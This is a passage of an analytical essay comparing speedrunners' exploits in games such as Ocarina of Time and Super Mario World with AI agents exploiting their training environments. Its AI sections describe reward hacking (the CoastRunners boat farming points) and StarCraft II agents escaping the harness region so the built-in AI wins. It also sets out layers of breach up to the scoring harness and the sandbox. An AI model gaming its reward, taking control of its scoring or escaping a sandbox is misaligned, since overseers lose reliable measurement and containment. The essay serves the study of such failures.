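# How exploitable simulated environments are: evidence from speedrunning and from AI agents

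## What it means to break the rules of a simulated environment

A simulated environment is a program that takes the actions of an agent, either a person or a piece of software, and computes what happens next. Examples include video games, the physics simulators in which researchers train robot controllers, and the artificial computer systems in which they test language models. The program enforces only the rules its programmers wrote, which often differ from the rules they intended. Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, have spent about three decades searching for such differences and publishing what they find. Researchers who train artificial agents keep reporting that their agents find them too, usually when nobody wanted them to. Together, these two records offer some evidence of how far a simulated environment can hold a capable agent to the rules its designers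 intended.

### Intended and implemented rules

Suppose a game's designers want players to fetch a key from the far end of a dungeon before they can enter a vault. The programmer attaches a check to the front of the vault's door, so that it opens only if the character has the key. Walls stand on either side of the door, so a check at the front seems to be enough. But a long jump into the corner where the wall and door meet pushes the character slightly into the wall. From there, the character can slide into the door from the side, where no check runs, and enter the vault without the key.

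The intended rules of a simulated environment are what its designers meant to be possible in it, and the implemented rules are what the program and the machine running it actually allow. Suppose the designers of a game intend that nobody can enter a vault without the key, but the program checks for the key only when someone enters through the front of the door. The two sets of rules nearly always agree in ordinary play, which is why testing misses gaps like this one. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in a real platform game, Celeste Classic, where a character can pass unharmed through deadly spikes by coming up from below.

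In *A Practiced Practice*, the games scholar Rainforest Scully-Blaker draws a similar line between implicit rules, which players assume because the game's world looks whole, and explicit rules, which govern it. Scully-Blaker adds that "explicit rules cannot be broken". This is correct, because an agent in a simulated environment can do only what the program allows. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, therefore compares a game's code to physics rather than to the rules of a sport. A player who walks through a wall breaks no law of the game's physics, just as a high jumper who invents a new technique breaks no law of nature. But game physics is much looser than real physics. Programmers write code that works well enough while players behave as expected, and the results can be drastic when they don't.

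An agent can therefore break only the intended rules, and someone has to say what those are. Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, objects that Scully-Blaker leaves this to the expectations of an "average player", whom nobody can identify. Walking through solid objects is also an awkward example of rule-breaking, since one dungeon in The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time requires players to walk through walls that look solid. Ricksand also points out that if everything in the code counts as permitted, cheat codes do too. Defining the rules by what the designers meant avoids both difficulties, because the designers put the false walls and the cheat codes there on purpose. Some cases remain hard, because designers rarely write down their intentions and never formed any about many odd tricks.

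Ricksand prefers the players' own distinction between a glitch (an unintended mechanic with an unintended result) and an exploit (an intended mechanic with an unintended result). Passing through the side of the vault door is a glitch. Letting the blast of one's own bomb throw the character across a gap is an exploit, because the designers meant explosions to push people. An *environment exploit* is any way to reach the stated goal through something that the implemented rules allow and the intended rules do not, so it can be either a glitch or an exploit in this sense. The broader term *breach* covers any event in which an agent acts outside the intended rules, whether or not it gains by doing so.

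People usually stay within the intended rules without trying. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, that human players' common sense and physical intuition lead them to respect limits that no program enforces. A trained agent has no such habits unless its training supplied them.

### The layers an exploit can reach

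A game runs on top of other things, and it makes a great difference which of them an agent breaches.

Game logic, the top layer, consists of the rules about doors, keys, damage and points. Breaking these rules gives the agent progress or resources it has not earned, as in the vault. It may also allow a sequence break, in which the agent does things out of the intended order or skips steps the designers meant to require. The rest of the game works as usual.

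The engine, which moves bodies and detects collisions, sits beneath the game's logic, and beneath the engine is the memory where the program stores the state of the world as numbers. A fault in collision detection is more useful than a fault in one door because it may let the agent pass through any wall in the game. Memory corruption, which means making a program overwrite or misread its own stored data, is more useful still because it lets the agent change the game world directly. Hemmingsen's example is Grand Theft Auto: Vice City, where players learned to hijack the pointer that determines which piece of the game's script runs next and could send it to the closing credits. The record for finishing the game fell from around 53 minutes to 12. The most extreme exploit is arbitrary code execution, in which the program runs instructions the player chooses, as in some runs of Super Mario World.

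An artificial agent also has a harness, the software that passes its actions to the environment and computes its score. A person at a console has almost nothing comparable. An agent that controls the harness controls how its score is measured, so it can score well without playing well, or without playing at all. In one anecdote collected by Dharna and colleagues, agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft II left the area where the harness gave them control, and the game's built-in AI took over and won for them.

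The next layer is the host computer, with its files, network connections and other programs. Evaluators who worry about this layer put the environment in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. An agent that breaches the sandbox can affect things that are not simulated. A breach at a higher layer does not necessarily give access to the host. For example, a player who gains full control of a game running in an emulator (a program that imitates a console) controls the imitation console, but would need a separate fault in the emulator to affect the computer underneath.

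The last layer is the physical surroundings, and the best illustration comes from real hardware. In an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), which Dharna and colleagues retell, an evolutionary algorithm configured circuits on a board of switches and transistors. The task was to produce a steady oscillation at 25,000 cycles per second, and the researchers deliberately withheld the capacitors that engineers would normally use to set the frequency. The search found a circuit with a near-perfect score, but its output fluctuated wildly on an oscilloscope. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver, using the tracks of the board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers, which nobody had listed as part of the task. Those signals were stable enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn the score. Speedrunners do something similar when they tilt the Ocarina of Time cartridge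 in its slot, which makes the game malfunction to their advantage.

### Exploits and badly chosen scores

An agent can succeed in a surprising way without breaking the environment's rules. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking, which means gaining reward in an effective but unintended way, into two overlapping categories. In the first, called reward misspecification, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well through behavior that is valid under the scoring rules but misses their purpose. In the second, the environment is too loosely constrained, and the agent gets around the challenge by using glitches and omissions in it. The usual fix is to change what the agent earns points for in the first case and to repair the environment in the second.

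The standard example of reward misspecification comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016). OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward, to train an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet without needing to finish the race, it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

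The CoastRunners boat is an excellent example of a badly designed score, but it is not evidence that agents break the rules of games, because the boat did nothing that the game's designers had ruled out. They meant boats to steer freely and targets to give points and reappear. A version of the game with no bugs would have produced the same result. Estimates of how easily agents can break the rules of simulated environments should therefore exclude such cases, which popular lists of AI misbehavior seldom do.

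The line between exploiting an environment and exploiting its reward is not always easy to draw. Dharna and colleagues call it "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the constraints jointly specify the task. They note that even the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had lacked a lagoon. They classify some cases by the repair the researchers chose. The StarCraft II agents count as exploiting the environment because the designers changed the boundary logic, but would have counted as exploiting the reward if the designers had added a penalty instead. This seems unsatisfactory, as the agents' behavior would have been identical. A better test is whether the agent did something the designers had meant to be impossible. By that test, the StarCraft II agents committed a breach in the harness, regardless of the repair. But the test does not settle every case.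 The evolved radio belongs in both categories, because it drew on a resource outside the intended task and also benefited from a scoring function that gave credit for amplified noise.

### Weird machines

Computer security has the most developed explanation of why a small fault can give an agent large powers. Communications of the ACM's *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory* describes exploits as techniques that repeatedly and reliably make a system behave against its builders' intent, and calls an exploit a constructive proof that the system is vulnerable. The idea of a "weird machine" explains why exploits are reliable. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk, and the security researcher Thomas Dullien formally defined it in 2017 in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

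Dullien starts from the machine the programmer wants, which has a set of intended states and a rule for moving between them on each input. Because no such machine is available, the programmer writes software that makes a general-purpose computer imitate it. The computer has far more possible states than the intended machine. Some represent intended states, and some are harmless intermediate steps between them. The rest are weird states, which correspond to nothing in the design. A computer can get into one through a programming mistake, a hardware fault or an error in copying the program.

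When a program enters a state its designers never planned, it keeps applying its ordinary operations, which the programmer wrote for sensible data, to data that no longer make sense. The result is a new computing device called a weird machine. Each input, such as a button press in a game, triggers one of those operations, so whoever supplies the inputs is in effect writing a program for this device. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the original design. The instructions available to the attacker are clumsy, and the attacker has to discover what they do.

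The vault door is a small example of this scheme. If the game's design never allows for a character in the vault without the key, then being there without it is a weird state, and every later event in the game operates on that state. The result is usually little more than a shortcut, but the effects can be far greater when the weird state is a corrupted table of objects in memory.

Dullien draws pessimistic conclusions for defenders. He argues that a program's complexity helps the attacker, and that with enough preparation time non-exploitability is "the exception, not the rule". Experts have repeatedly and wrongly declared some fault harmless. But Dullien also proves that a small program can be designed to withstand a specific attack. His example is a server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password, and an attacker who may halt the program once and flip a single bit of its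 main memory. If the programmer has stored the secrets in linked lists, where each record holds the address of the next, the flipped bit can make the program misread its own records and hand over a secret. With a plain flat table, the flip helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra requests would, which is negligible against some four billion possible passwords.

Simulated environments in which many parts interact resemble the linked lists far more than the flat table, so a first fault in them is likely to be useful to a player. The theory takes that first fault as given and does not predict how often a determined player will find one. That is an empirical question, and most of the data on it come from speedrunners.

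### How speedrunning works

Speedrunners compete to finish a game in the shortest time, mostly on public leaderboards. The largest site, speedrun.com, has 2.4 million registered users and over 5.4 million runs, according to Cook and colleagues. Each game has several categories. In "any%" the runner may reach the end by almost any means, while "100%" usually also requires most or all of the optional items and objectives. "Glitchless" categories exclude glitches, but each game's community has to decide which ones. Ricksand reports that the rules for Ocarina of Time describe glitches as hard to define, and that runners voted on which techniques to ban. Hemmingsen knows of no category that excludes even most glitches. The role-playing game Morrowind has nearly 450 quests, and in 2020 the record in its "No Major Glitches" category was 4 minutes and 56 seconds.

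Many people contribute to speedrunning without racing. Glitch hunters probe the parts of a game they think may be vulnerable, often by trying tricks that worked in other games, since developers share engines and programming habits. They find many glitches by accident, and it can take a long time before anyone sees a use for one.

Tool-assisted speedruns do not depend on human reflexes. The player uses an emulator that advances the game one frame at a time, a frame being one step of the game's clock, or about a sixtieth of a second on many older consoles. The player tries an input and, if the result is poor, returns to a saved state and tries another. The finished run is a list of inputs with exact timings, which software replays from the start. Because the game responds the same way to the same inputs, anyone with the same game and emulator can check the run. Players may inspect the game's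 memory while they work, but the finished run acts on the game only through its inputs. The method exposes faults that normal play would never reveal, and runners have later learned to perform by hand some tricks they once thought required a tool.

According to Hemmingsen, speedrunners forbid modified hardware (which includes tilting the cartridge), changes to the game's code, spliced recordings and cheat codes. Their records are therefore evidence of how exploitable a game's logic, engine and memory are through the controller. They provide almost no evidence about harnesses or sandboxes, which a runner has no reason to attack.

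Artificial agents have often had less access to a game than human runners do. According to Cook and colleagues, researchers tend to give an agent a simplified list of legal moves, which may leave out the actions a glitch requires. Runners of Resident Evil 7 change the frame rate in the graphics menu several times during a run, but Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that has been able to use a settings menu. Super Mario Bros. runs at about 60 frames per second, but agents in a well-known research competition based on it chose an action only 25 times per second, too seldom for any trick that depends on a single frame. When an agent restricted in these ways finds no exploits, it may have lacked the means to perform them.

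## Metroid Prime and Ocarina of Time: reaching the end out of order

Players coined the term "sequence break" in January 2003, two months after the release of Metroid Prime, an adventure game for Nintendo's GameCube console. The player explores a large connected world, and new equipment opens up places that were out of reach. The designers meant players to defeat Thardus, a rock monster, before they could collect the Ice Beam and the Gravity Suit. On January 18 a player named Steven Banks got both items before defeating Thardus and described this on a message board. The term came out of the discussion that followed.

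The designers blocked the route with a wall that players were supposed to climb using the Spider Ball, a device that clings to tracks like the one on this wall. Players receive it for beating Thardus. Metroid2002's *Ice Beam Before Thardus*, an early page by players, describes two ways up without it. In one, the character rolls into a ball and drops bombs that throw it upward, each blast adding height. In the other, which players found far easier, the character jumps and catches on the track itself.

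Neither method corrupts any data. Both work because the designers assumed that anyone at the top of the track must have the Spider Ball, so the game does not check for it there. Further along the same route, a door opens only to a weapon called the Wave Beam, so players still had to get that first.

Getting one item early can let players get others early. According to Metroid2002, players who collect enough equipment out of order can skip Thardus. They can also fight it with the Plasma Beam, which players following the intended order don't have yet. The designers made Thardus weak to that weapon, so perhaps someone on the team had considered that players might do this.

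Later versions of Metroid Prime blocked some of the better-known sequence breaks, according to the interviewer in *Interview with LeRoy Strauss* on the fan site Samus.co.uk. Strauss, who spoke for the developer's side, did not know who had ordered the changes and said that some things are simply unforeseen. According to a runner's notes at Speed Demos Archive, the developers of the sequel fixed some bugs and introduced others.

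### Ocarina of Time, from skipped temples to a warp

Nintendo released The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time for the Nintendo 64 in November 1998. The hero, Link, starts as a child and clears three dungeons to win three Spiritual Stones, which open the Door of Time. Behind it is the Master Sword, and taking it makes him an adult. He must then clear five temples for their medallions before he can enter the castle of the villain Ganondorf, beat him, escape the collapsing tower and kill him in his monstrous form, Ganon. Finishing the game takes an ordinary player about 30 hours, according to Digital Trends' *How Zelda*.

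From 2003 to 2005, speedrunners cut the *Ocarina of Time* record from seven hours to five. According to Ray's *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in 'Ocarina of Time'*, they used few glitches, partly because the main keeper of records banned them. The first big cut came from Japan in 2006. The game checks for only two medallions before it opens the way into the castle, those from the Shadow and Spirit temples. A player who had those two would normally have the rest. A runner named Seven Blanks therefore skipped the other three temples and finished in under three and a half hours, more than an hour faster than the previous record.

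In April 2007 players found a way to overwrite parts of the game's memory. When Link empties or fills a bottle, the game updates his inventory, and it finds the place to update by counting from the button that holds the bottle. Players already knew a glitch that put a bottle on the button reserved for the sword. Counting from that button led to the wrong place, and the game wrote the bottle's data over other data because it didn't check that the place was meant for bottles. The player Acryte worked out how to overwrite the record of medallions, including the two that matter. Ray reports that this trick, Reverse Bottle Adventure, made all the adult temples unnecessary and had roughly halved the record time by late 2008, to an hour and twenty minutes.

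Players took longer to get past the Door of Time. In 2008 a player named Mitijitsu found a way to pass through the door while it was shut, by hitting it with enough momentum. This skips all three childhood dungeons, as Scully-Blaker notes. The game checks for the stones only when it opens the door. After Link takes the sword, the stones even appear on their altar, although nobody has put them there. Players found this gap in collision detection about a year after the memory corruption, although it is a much simpler fault. Evidently they do not always find the simplest faults first.

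The most famous skip, "Ganondoor", followed in 2012. *Zelda Runners Sequence Break* (Crombie, 2018) explains that the game keeps a numbered list of all the ways Link can arrive somewhere. Each place has several neighboring entries, for child or adult, day or night, and any cutscenes (short cinematic scenes) that play there. The game selects a cutscene by adding to the place's number.

When Link beats a boss, a blue light should carry him out of the dungeon and start a cutscene. Players found they could keep control of him inside the light and leave through a door at the same moment. The game then adds the number for the cutscene to the number for the wrong place. It doesn't check that the two belong together, so the sum can point to a different part of the game. From the first dungeon, the sum points to the escape from Ganondorf's tower, which Crombie attributes to "pure, unadulterated luck".

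Runners had just set a record of 46:52 by using a related warp to reach the ending from one of the adult temples. In April 2012 the runner ZFG used Ganondoor to finish in 34:59, almost 12 minutes faster. Kotaku's *After 14 Years, Ocarina of Time Can Now be Beaten* shows that the best time fell below 24 minutes before the end of the month. Crombie estimates that Ganondoor skips more than 90 percent of the game.

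It also brings Link to the final boss as a child, without the Master Sword, the only weapon that can finish the fight. During the fight, a cutscene shows the sword being knocked out of Link's hand and leaves it on the ground, where he can pick it up even though he never had it. The designers had no reason to test the fight without the sword, since they thought players couldn't get there without it.

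### Running code through the controller

Progress then slowed. The record stood at 18:10 in mid-2014 and reached 16:58 after what GamesRadar's *After four years speedrunners have finally beat Ocarina of Time* describes as a four-year effort. In November 2018, Crombie asked two runners whether players had nearly exhausted the game. Both runners, who were proved right within a year, said no, and one did not think players were even close.

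In October 2019 a player noticed that an object caught by Link's boomerang turned into a door when Link changed rooms. The notes to a tool-assisted run at TASVideos explain why. The console cannot hold the whole world in memory, so the game loads and removes objects as Link moves around. If it removes an object he is holding, it keeps writing that object's position and rotation to the same place in memory, which may now hold something else. Security engineers call this kind of fault a use-after-free bug, and runners call the trick stale reference manipulation.

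Two weeks after reporting the oddity, the same player used it to change the contents of treasure chests. Another two weeks later, players achieved arbitrary code execution by making the game run data they had prepared, such as the name they gave Link, as code. That was in November 2019, 21 years after the game's release. Reid's *Ocarina of Time* (2026) dates the glitch to January 2020, but TechSpot reported that month that players had found it the previous October. Most people probably heard of it in January, because players started breaking records then.

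Record times fell very fast. TheGamer reported a time of 12:59 in January 2020, and Nintendo Life (2020) reported 9:56 in February. By the time the Digital Trends article appeared, after July 2022, the record was under 3 minutes and 55 seconds. Runners now jump from the forest where the game begins to the closing credits. Kotaku Australia points out that this skips even the two boss fights that Ganondoor still required.

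Players had seen a similar oddity in 2007, according to TASVideos, but the fault went unexplained for 12 years. Much better tools for inspecting the game's memory then let them go from finding a strange door to running their own code in about a month. Most of the delay came from not understanding the game, and very little from the difficulty of using the fault.

A demonstration at Summer Games Done Quick 2022, a speedrunning marathon for charity, illustrated how much control this allows. It used TASBot, a device that sends a prepared list of inputs to a console's controller ports far faster than a person could. *TASBot OoT ACE* (dwangoAC, 2022) explains that a human runner helped set up the glitch, after which the console read the signals from its controllers as instructions. The team used them to add new graphics, music and messages from the online audience to an unmodified copy of the game,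 sending everything through the controller ports. PC Gamer's *This Zelda 'speedrun' is legit one of the greatest things* reports that Link even obtained the Triforce, a relic long rumored among fans to be somewhere in the game.

Runners allow code execution in only one of the game's main categories, because it would make the others pointless. They still find new exploits for the other categories. Zelda Dungeon's *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes* reports that in January 2024, 25 years after the game's release, a runner found another warp, partly by luck. It depends on having too many solid objects loaded at once, and it is faster than Ganondoor in the category without stale references.

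The table sets out the main steps in both games.

| Exploit | Layer | Time after release | Missing check | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metroid Prime: early Ice Beam | Game logic | 2 months | Whether a player at the top of the climb has the Spider Ball | The need to beat one boss first |
| Ocarina: two medallions | Game logic | About 8 years | Whether the player has the other three temple medallions | Three of the five adult temples |
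| Ocarina: Reverse Bottle Adventure | Memory | 8 years | Whether a bottle's data is going to a place for bottles | All five adult temples |
| Ocarina: Door of Time skip | Engine | About 10 years | Whether a player past the door has the stones | The three childhood dungeons |
| Ocarina: Ganondoor | Engine (scene loading) | 13 years | Whether a cutscene belongs to the place Link is entering | Over 90 percent of the game |
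| Ocarina: code execution | Memory | 21 years | Whether an object in Link's hands still exists | Every boss and nearly everything else |

### Why large worlds leave gaps

Developers know about sequence breaks and try to prevent them. Kazuya Takahashi, a director of Nintendo's Donkey Kong Bananza, says in Game Informer's *You Can Skip Locations And Parts Of The Story* (2025) that the developers use the same term and normally add restrictions. But they can block a route only after someone has thought of it. In *‘It Probably Went Too Far’ Say Donkey Kong Bananza’s Creators* (Shea, 2026), Tatsuya Kurihara, a programmer on the same game, describes combining every available trick to reach places that looked off limits. This is the right kind of test, but a development team can run it only for so long, while Zelda Dungeon counts 1,135 recorded runners in a single category of Ocarina of Time.

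The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of things in the game. If a game has 50 moves, items and kinds of object in total, testers can try each one alone in an afternoon, but there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Ganondoor needs at least three things that work correctly on their own: an item, the light that appears after a boss, and a door.

A three-dimensional world multiplies these combinations, because it matters where and when the player does something. Link can hit a wall at any angle and at many speeds, and a wall that stops him when he walks may not stop him when he leaps. Some events also take effect after a delay. If Link picks up an item underwater, the game doesn't award it until he surfaces, and Ray describes how players learned to change which item they would get before then. Loading is the least visible factor. TASVideos notes that the arrangement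 of objects in Ocarina's memory depends on the route Link has taken and even on where the camera is pointing. A designer placing an object in a scene is unlikely to check for such effects.

Developers could close more gaps by restricting players more, but this tends to spoil the game. In Nintendo's *Ask the Developer Vol. 9*, the makers of a later Zelda game, Tears of the Kingdom, say that defining how people should play makes a game increasingly linear. Developers therefore leave some gaps open on purpose. Kenta Motokura, the producer of Donkey Kong Bananza, told Shea that the Super Mario Odyssey team left in some terrain that players might manage to climb, because they might enjoy climbing it. Since the team chose to allow this, climbing that terrain does not count as a breach.

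Large worlds may not be unusually easy to exploit. Scully-Blaker knew of no evidence that particular genres or periods produce more exploitable games, although the two runs compared in the article do fit the idea that larger worlds are easier to exploit. In the flat world of Super Mario Bros., the runner used minor oversights but mostly respected the boundaries of the levels. In the three-dimensional Super Mario 64, which normally requires 70 stars, another runner finished in under seven minutes with none. But two hand-picked games are weak evidence, and Ocarina of Time has received far more attention than most games.

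Serious faults can also go unnoticed in small games for a long time. Players found one in Super Mario Bros. that allows code execution after forty years. The size of a world probably affects how many exploits players find, and how soon, more than it affects whether any exist.

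## Super Mario World: turning game objects into program code

Nintendo released Super Mario World for the Super Nintendo Entertainment System (SNES) in 1990. It is a two-dimensional platform game, far smaller than Ocarina of Time. Mario runs and jumps through a series of levels, often riding Yoshi, a dinosaur that eats most of what its tongue touches, and fights the villain Bowser at the end. By 2012 players could take over the game's program using only the controllers, seven years before they managed this in Ocarina of Time. They published a detailed account of how they did it.

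### How positions become instructions

A processor runs a program one instruction at a time. Each instruction is a number stored in memory, and the processor keeps the address of the next one. The game's instructions are on the cartridge. The console's working memory holds information that changes during play, such as the positions of enemies and shells, also as numbers. If the processor reaches the address of one of these numbers, it runs that number as an instruction.

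Suppose that on an imaginary console the instruction 12 means "jump to the part of the program with the following number", and that part 90 is the closing credits. A player leaves one shell 12 pixels from the left edge of the level and the next shell 90 pixels from it, so the memory holds 12 and then 90. The game normally uses these numbers only to draw the shells, but if the processor continues from that spot in memory, it executes them as an instruction to jump to the credits.

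The player still needs a fault that sends the processor there. The electronics site Hackaday explains one that runners have often used. Each kind of object in the game has a set of yes-or-no labels, one of which marks the things that give Mario a new power when Yoshi eats them. Mushrooms have this label, and so does Chargin' Chuck, an enemy in American football gear. This is normally harmless, because another label stops Yoshi from eating Chucks. But if Mario and Yoshi take the same coin at the same moment, the game records that Yoshi's mouth is full but not what is in it, and a Chuck that appears just then can be treated as the contents. When Yoshi swallows it, the game looks for the routine that grants the Chuck's power. The programmers never wrote one, because Yoshi was not supposed to eat Chucks, so the game takes a meaningless address and the processor continues from there.

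The SNES does nothing to prevent this. A player called p4plus2, who documented an early version of the trick, wrote on TASVideos that the console "just executes opcodes", the numbers that stand for instructions. Most modern processors can treat a region of memory as data only and refuse to run anything stored in it. With that protection, the game would have crashed. But players could still have overwritten data, which was enough to skip the adult temples in Ocarina of Time.

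A very small program can end Super Mario World. According to p4plus2, the game runs in a loop and checks one number on each pass to see which mode it is in. One mode runs the levels, several run the credits, and the last, for the "The End" screen, does nothing. The loop does not check whether the player has beaten Bowser, so a player who can change the mode number can finish the game.

Object positions are an awkward way to write even a small program. Masterjun (2013) explains in *Submission #3957* that the game stores four numbers for each image it draws, and a player can realistically control only the two that give its position. Masterjun therefore used objects to write little more than a jump to the place where the console records which controller buttons are down. In weird-machine terms, this used a clumsy instruction set to reach a better one. After the jump, the console read the button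 presses as instructions, and changing the buttons supplied new ones.

### From a puzzling recording to total control

A Japanese player called anta was the first to reach the credits this way, and posted a recording of the inputs with notes in Japanese. Other players replayed the recording in an emulator and worked out what it did. In an early write-up on TASVideos, one of them roughly guessed that the odds of the glitch happening by chance were about one in a billion. Players who can read the game's memory and return to saved states don't depend on those odds, because they can arrange the conditions on purpose.

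Masterjun did so in a run of 2 minutes and 36 seconds, which players nominated for TASVideos' *SNES TAS of 2012* award. The trick needed particular random numbers. Stranded fish advance the game's random number generator whenever they bounce, so Masterjun waited while fish flopped hundreds of times. Even with this delay, the run was much faster than any that played through the game. TASVideos' *Game Version #3712 Super Mario World (USA).sfc* lists a best time of 9 minutes and 54 seconds in the ordinary category with warps, only 71 seconds faster than the slowest run published there.

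Players disagreed about what kind of run this was. In the discussion on TASVideos, Catastrophe distinguished it from runs that walk out of bounds and from runs that overwrite memory, such as those using the bottle glitch in Ocarina of Time. Catastrophe said that the player had changed what the game executes, and that the path to victory "did not exist when the game was powered on". This seems right about the path, although the ending was already on the cartridge. The site created a new label for runs that corrupt memory and accepted the run.

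Anta had also found a version of the glitch in another level, but it worked only because of a bug in the emulator. An emulator is a simulated environment, and its rules can differ from those of the console it imitates. In April 2013 Masterjun finished a run of 1 minute and 40 seconds that worked on a real SNES. The real console takes longer than the emulator to update its record of which buttons are pressed, so Masterjun had to solve a timing problem that the emulator had hidden.

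In January 2014 Masterjun used the same fault to make Super Mario World run working versions of Pong and Snake instead of the credits. TASBot played the run on a real console at Awesome Games Done Quick (AGDQ), a charity speedrunning marathon. Hackaday's *Teaching Mario to Play Pong and Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* (2014) reports that the cartridge was unmodified. The two games, which Masterjun had written and TASBot had sent in through the controller ports, appeared after about 100 seconds of odd-looking play.

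*Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) reports that, in the setup used for the run, TASBot could send 48 bytes per frame through this channel, or almost 2,900 bytes a second, using adapters that connect eight controllers. That is ample for small games on a console of this age. The run shows what a player can do after gaining what the community calls "total control". The TASVideos judge noted that it neither finishes Super Mario World nor tries to be fast.

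Four months later, Masterjun (2014) switched to the Chuck fault in *Submission #4315* and reached the credits in 41.98 seconds. This fault sends the processor to an address with no memory behind it, so the SNES uses the last number on its wires as the next instruction. Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019) explain in *Submission #6432* that the processor then runs hundreds of junk instructions and happens to reach the controller data, which they call a miracle. Their run, from June 2019, takes 41.68 seconds. They also wrote shorter programs that worked in an emulator but not on a console.

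That record still stood in early 2026, although players were still finding new exploits. TASVideos' *User Files for Super Mario World* includes an August 2025 run in which oddboo used a different fault and came within 44 frames of the record. *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026), from July 2026, showcases code execution in the game for 2 hours and 42 minutes.

### From tools to human hands

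At first, the glitch was so complex that it appeared only in tool-assisted runs, where software enters the inputs, according to PopGeeks' *Glitch makes Super Mario World beatable in five minutes*. These runs change the buttons pressed on several controllers from one frame to the next, in exact combinations, which no person can do.

A runner called Jeffw356 then did it by hand in an emulator, according to The A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes*. In January 2015, SethBling did it on an original console in 5 minutes and 59.6 seconds. A day later he cut his time to 4:49, ten seconds faster than Jeffw356. Kotaku Australia reported the console run in *Near-Impossible Super Mario World Glitch Done For First Time On SNES*, then published a guide, *How To Pull Off Super Mario World's Most Incredible Glitch*. By February, another runner had finished in under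 two minutes, according to freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015).

The runners could not match the software's speed, so they changed the trick to need less of it. In SethBling's version, the positions of objects encode the whole jump to the credits, so nobody has to send instructions through the controllers frame by frame. The objects have to be in exactly the right places, but a person can take a few minutes to put them there. SethBling performed the trick without tools, though a reader's comment at Hackaday says that he practiced with an emulator script that showed where each object should go, and then memorized the positions.

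Later runners went back to using the controllers, in a way that people could manage. Vice's *Watch Someone Beat Super Mario World in 55 Seconds* reports that SethBling finished in 54.56 seconds at the end of January 2018, beating a record of 1:13.32. *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute* (Key, 2018) describes the setup, in which certain buttons are held down on four controllers. The held buttons supply part of the code, so the runner arranges fewer objects and doesn't have to press buttons in rapid sequence.

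In June 2020, the Brazilian runner FURiOUS set a human record of 41.022 seconds, beating a time by SethBling, according to Guinness World Records' *Super Mario World 0 exit completed in 41.022 seconds to break record*. This time isn't directly comparable to the tool-assisted record of 41.68 seconds, because TASVideos starts timing when the console powers on and human runners start later.

People have also reproduced the more powerful trick. Digital Trends reports that SethBling was the first to program a complete game inside Super Mario World by hand, using only the cartridge, a console and a controller.

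This doesn't show that an average player could have done the same. Kotaku Australia's *People Can Now Beat Super Mario World In Less Than A Minute* calls SethBling a programmer, and FURiOUS develops software for a living. But neither had to discover the original fault. That took a group of specialists with emulators and a good understanding of the console. Within months of the specialists publishing their work, other people had turned the trick into something they could do by hand.

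### What rerecord counts measure

TASVideos' *Glossary of terms* defines a tool-assisted run's rerecord count as the number of times the player loads a saved state while recording. Each load discards the inputs after that point, so the count is roughly the number of retries that went into the recording. It is only a rough guide to how hard an exploit was to find. A retry may cover only a few frames, so 7,536 rerecords are far less work than 7,536 attempts at the whole game.

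The counts for the main Super Mario World runs do not follow the novelty of what the players did.

| Tool-assisted run | Time | Rerecords | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 1:39.74 | 45,875 | A credits glitch that works on a real console |
| January 2014 | 2:25.19 | 7,536 | Pong and Snake inside the game |
| May 2014 | 0:41.98 | 6,394 | A much faster route through another fault |
| June 2019 | 0:41.68 | 23,139 | Eight frames saved over the previous record |

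The January 2014 run has a low count partly because Masterjun reused the setup from the existing credits run. In 2019 the players already knew the fault and the route, yet they used more than three times as many rerecords to save about an eighth of a second, or nearly 2,900 for each frame saved. Most of the 23,139 rerecords therefore went into polishing, so the total is a poor measure of how long it took to discover that Yoshi could eat a Chuck.

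A TASVideos administrator has listed other problems with the number. It leaves out research such as reading the game's code or testing ideas in a separate file, and players can set it to any value. Search software can also raise it through automatic retries, which take no human effort. For years the site tried to exclude these retries from the main count.

A rerecord count can carry over from one run to another. TASVideos lists Oddboo's August 2025 run twice, in two file formats, with 1,839 rerecords in one and 23,164 in the other. The second count is 25 more than the 2019 record's. Whoever converted the run probably started from a copy of the 2019 file, which already contained that record's count.

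Runs also draw on research from earlier runs, but that research isn't included in any count. Super Mario World has 96 exits, and an older tool-assisted run that finds them all without code execution takes 1 hour and 15 minutes. *Submission #10095* (IgorOliveira66X, 2025), from December 2025, finds all 96 in 18 minutes and 27 seconds by running code that completes each level on the first possible frame. It builds on a run IgorOliveira66X made earlier that year and on more than a decade of other people's research.

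## Super Mario Bros.: a code-execution fault found after forty years

Nintendo released Super Mario Bros. in September 1985. Players have achieved arbitrary code execution in many other Mario games, as Kotaku notes, but until 2026 nobody had managed it in the original using only the controllers. Some of the people who eventually did it had thought it impossible. The game is therefore a good test of how much we can infer when people search for an exploit for a long time and don't find one.

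### What the searchers were doing

The game's leaderboard lists about 2,180 runners. Andrew Gardikis, an early runner, finished in 5:00.355 in 2007. Niftski set the current record of 4:54.299 on October 31, 2026, about six seconds faster than Gardikis's time nineteen years earlier. Niftski had been trying to set the record for seven years, according to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record*.

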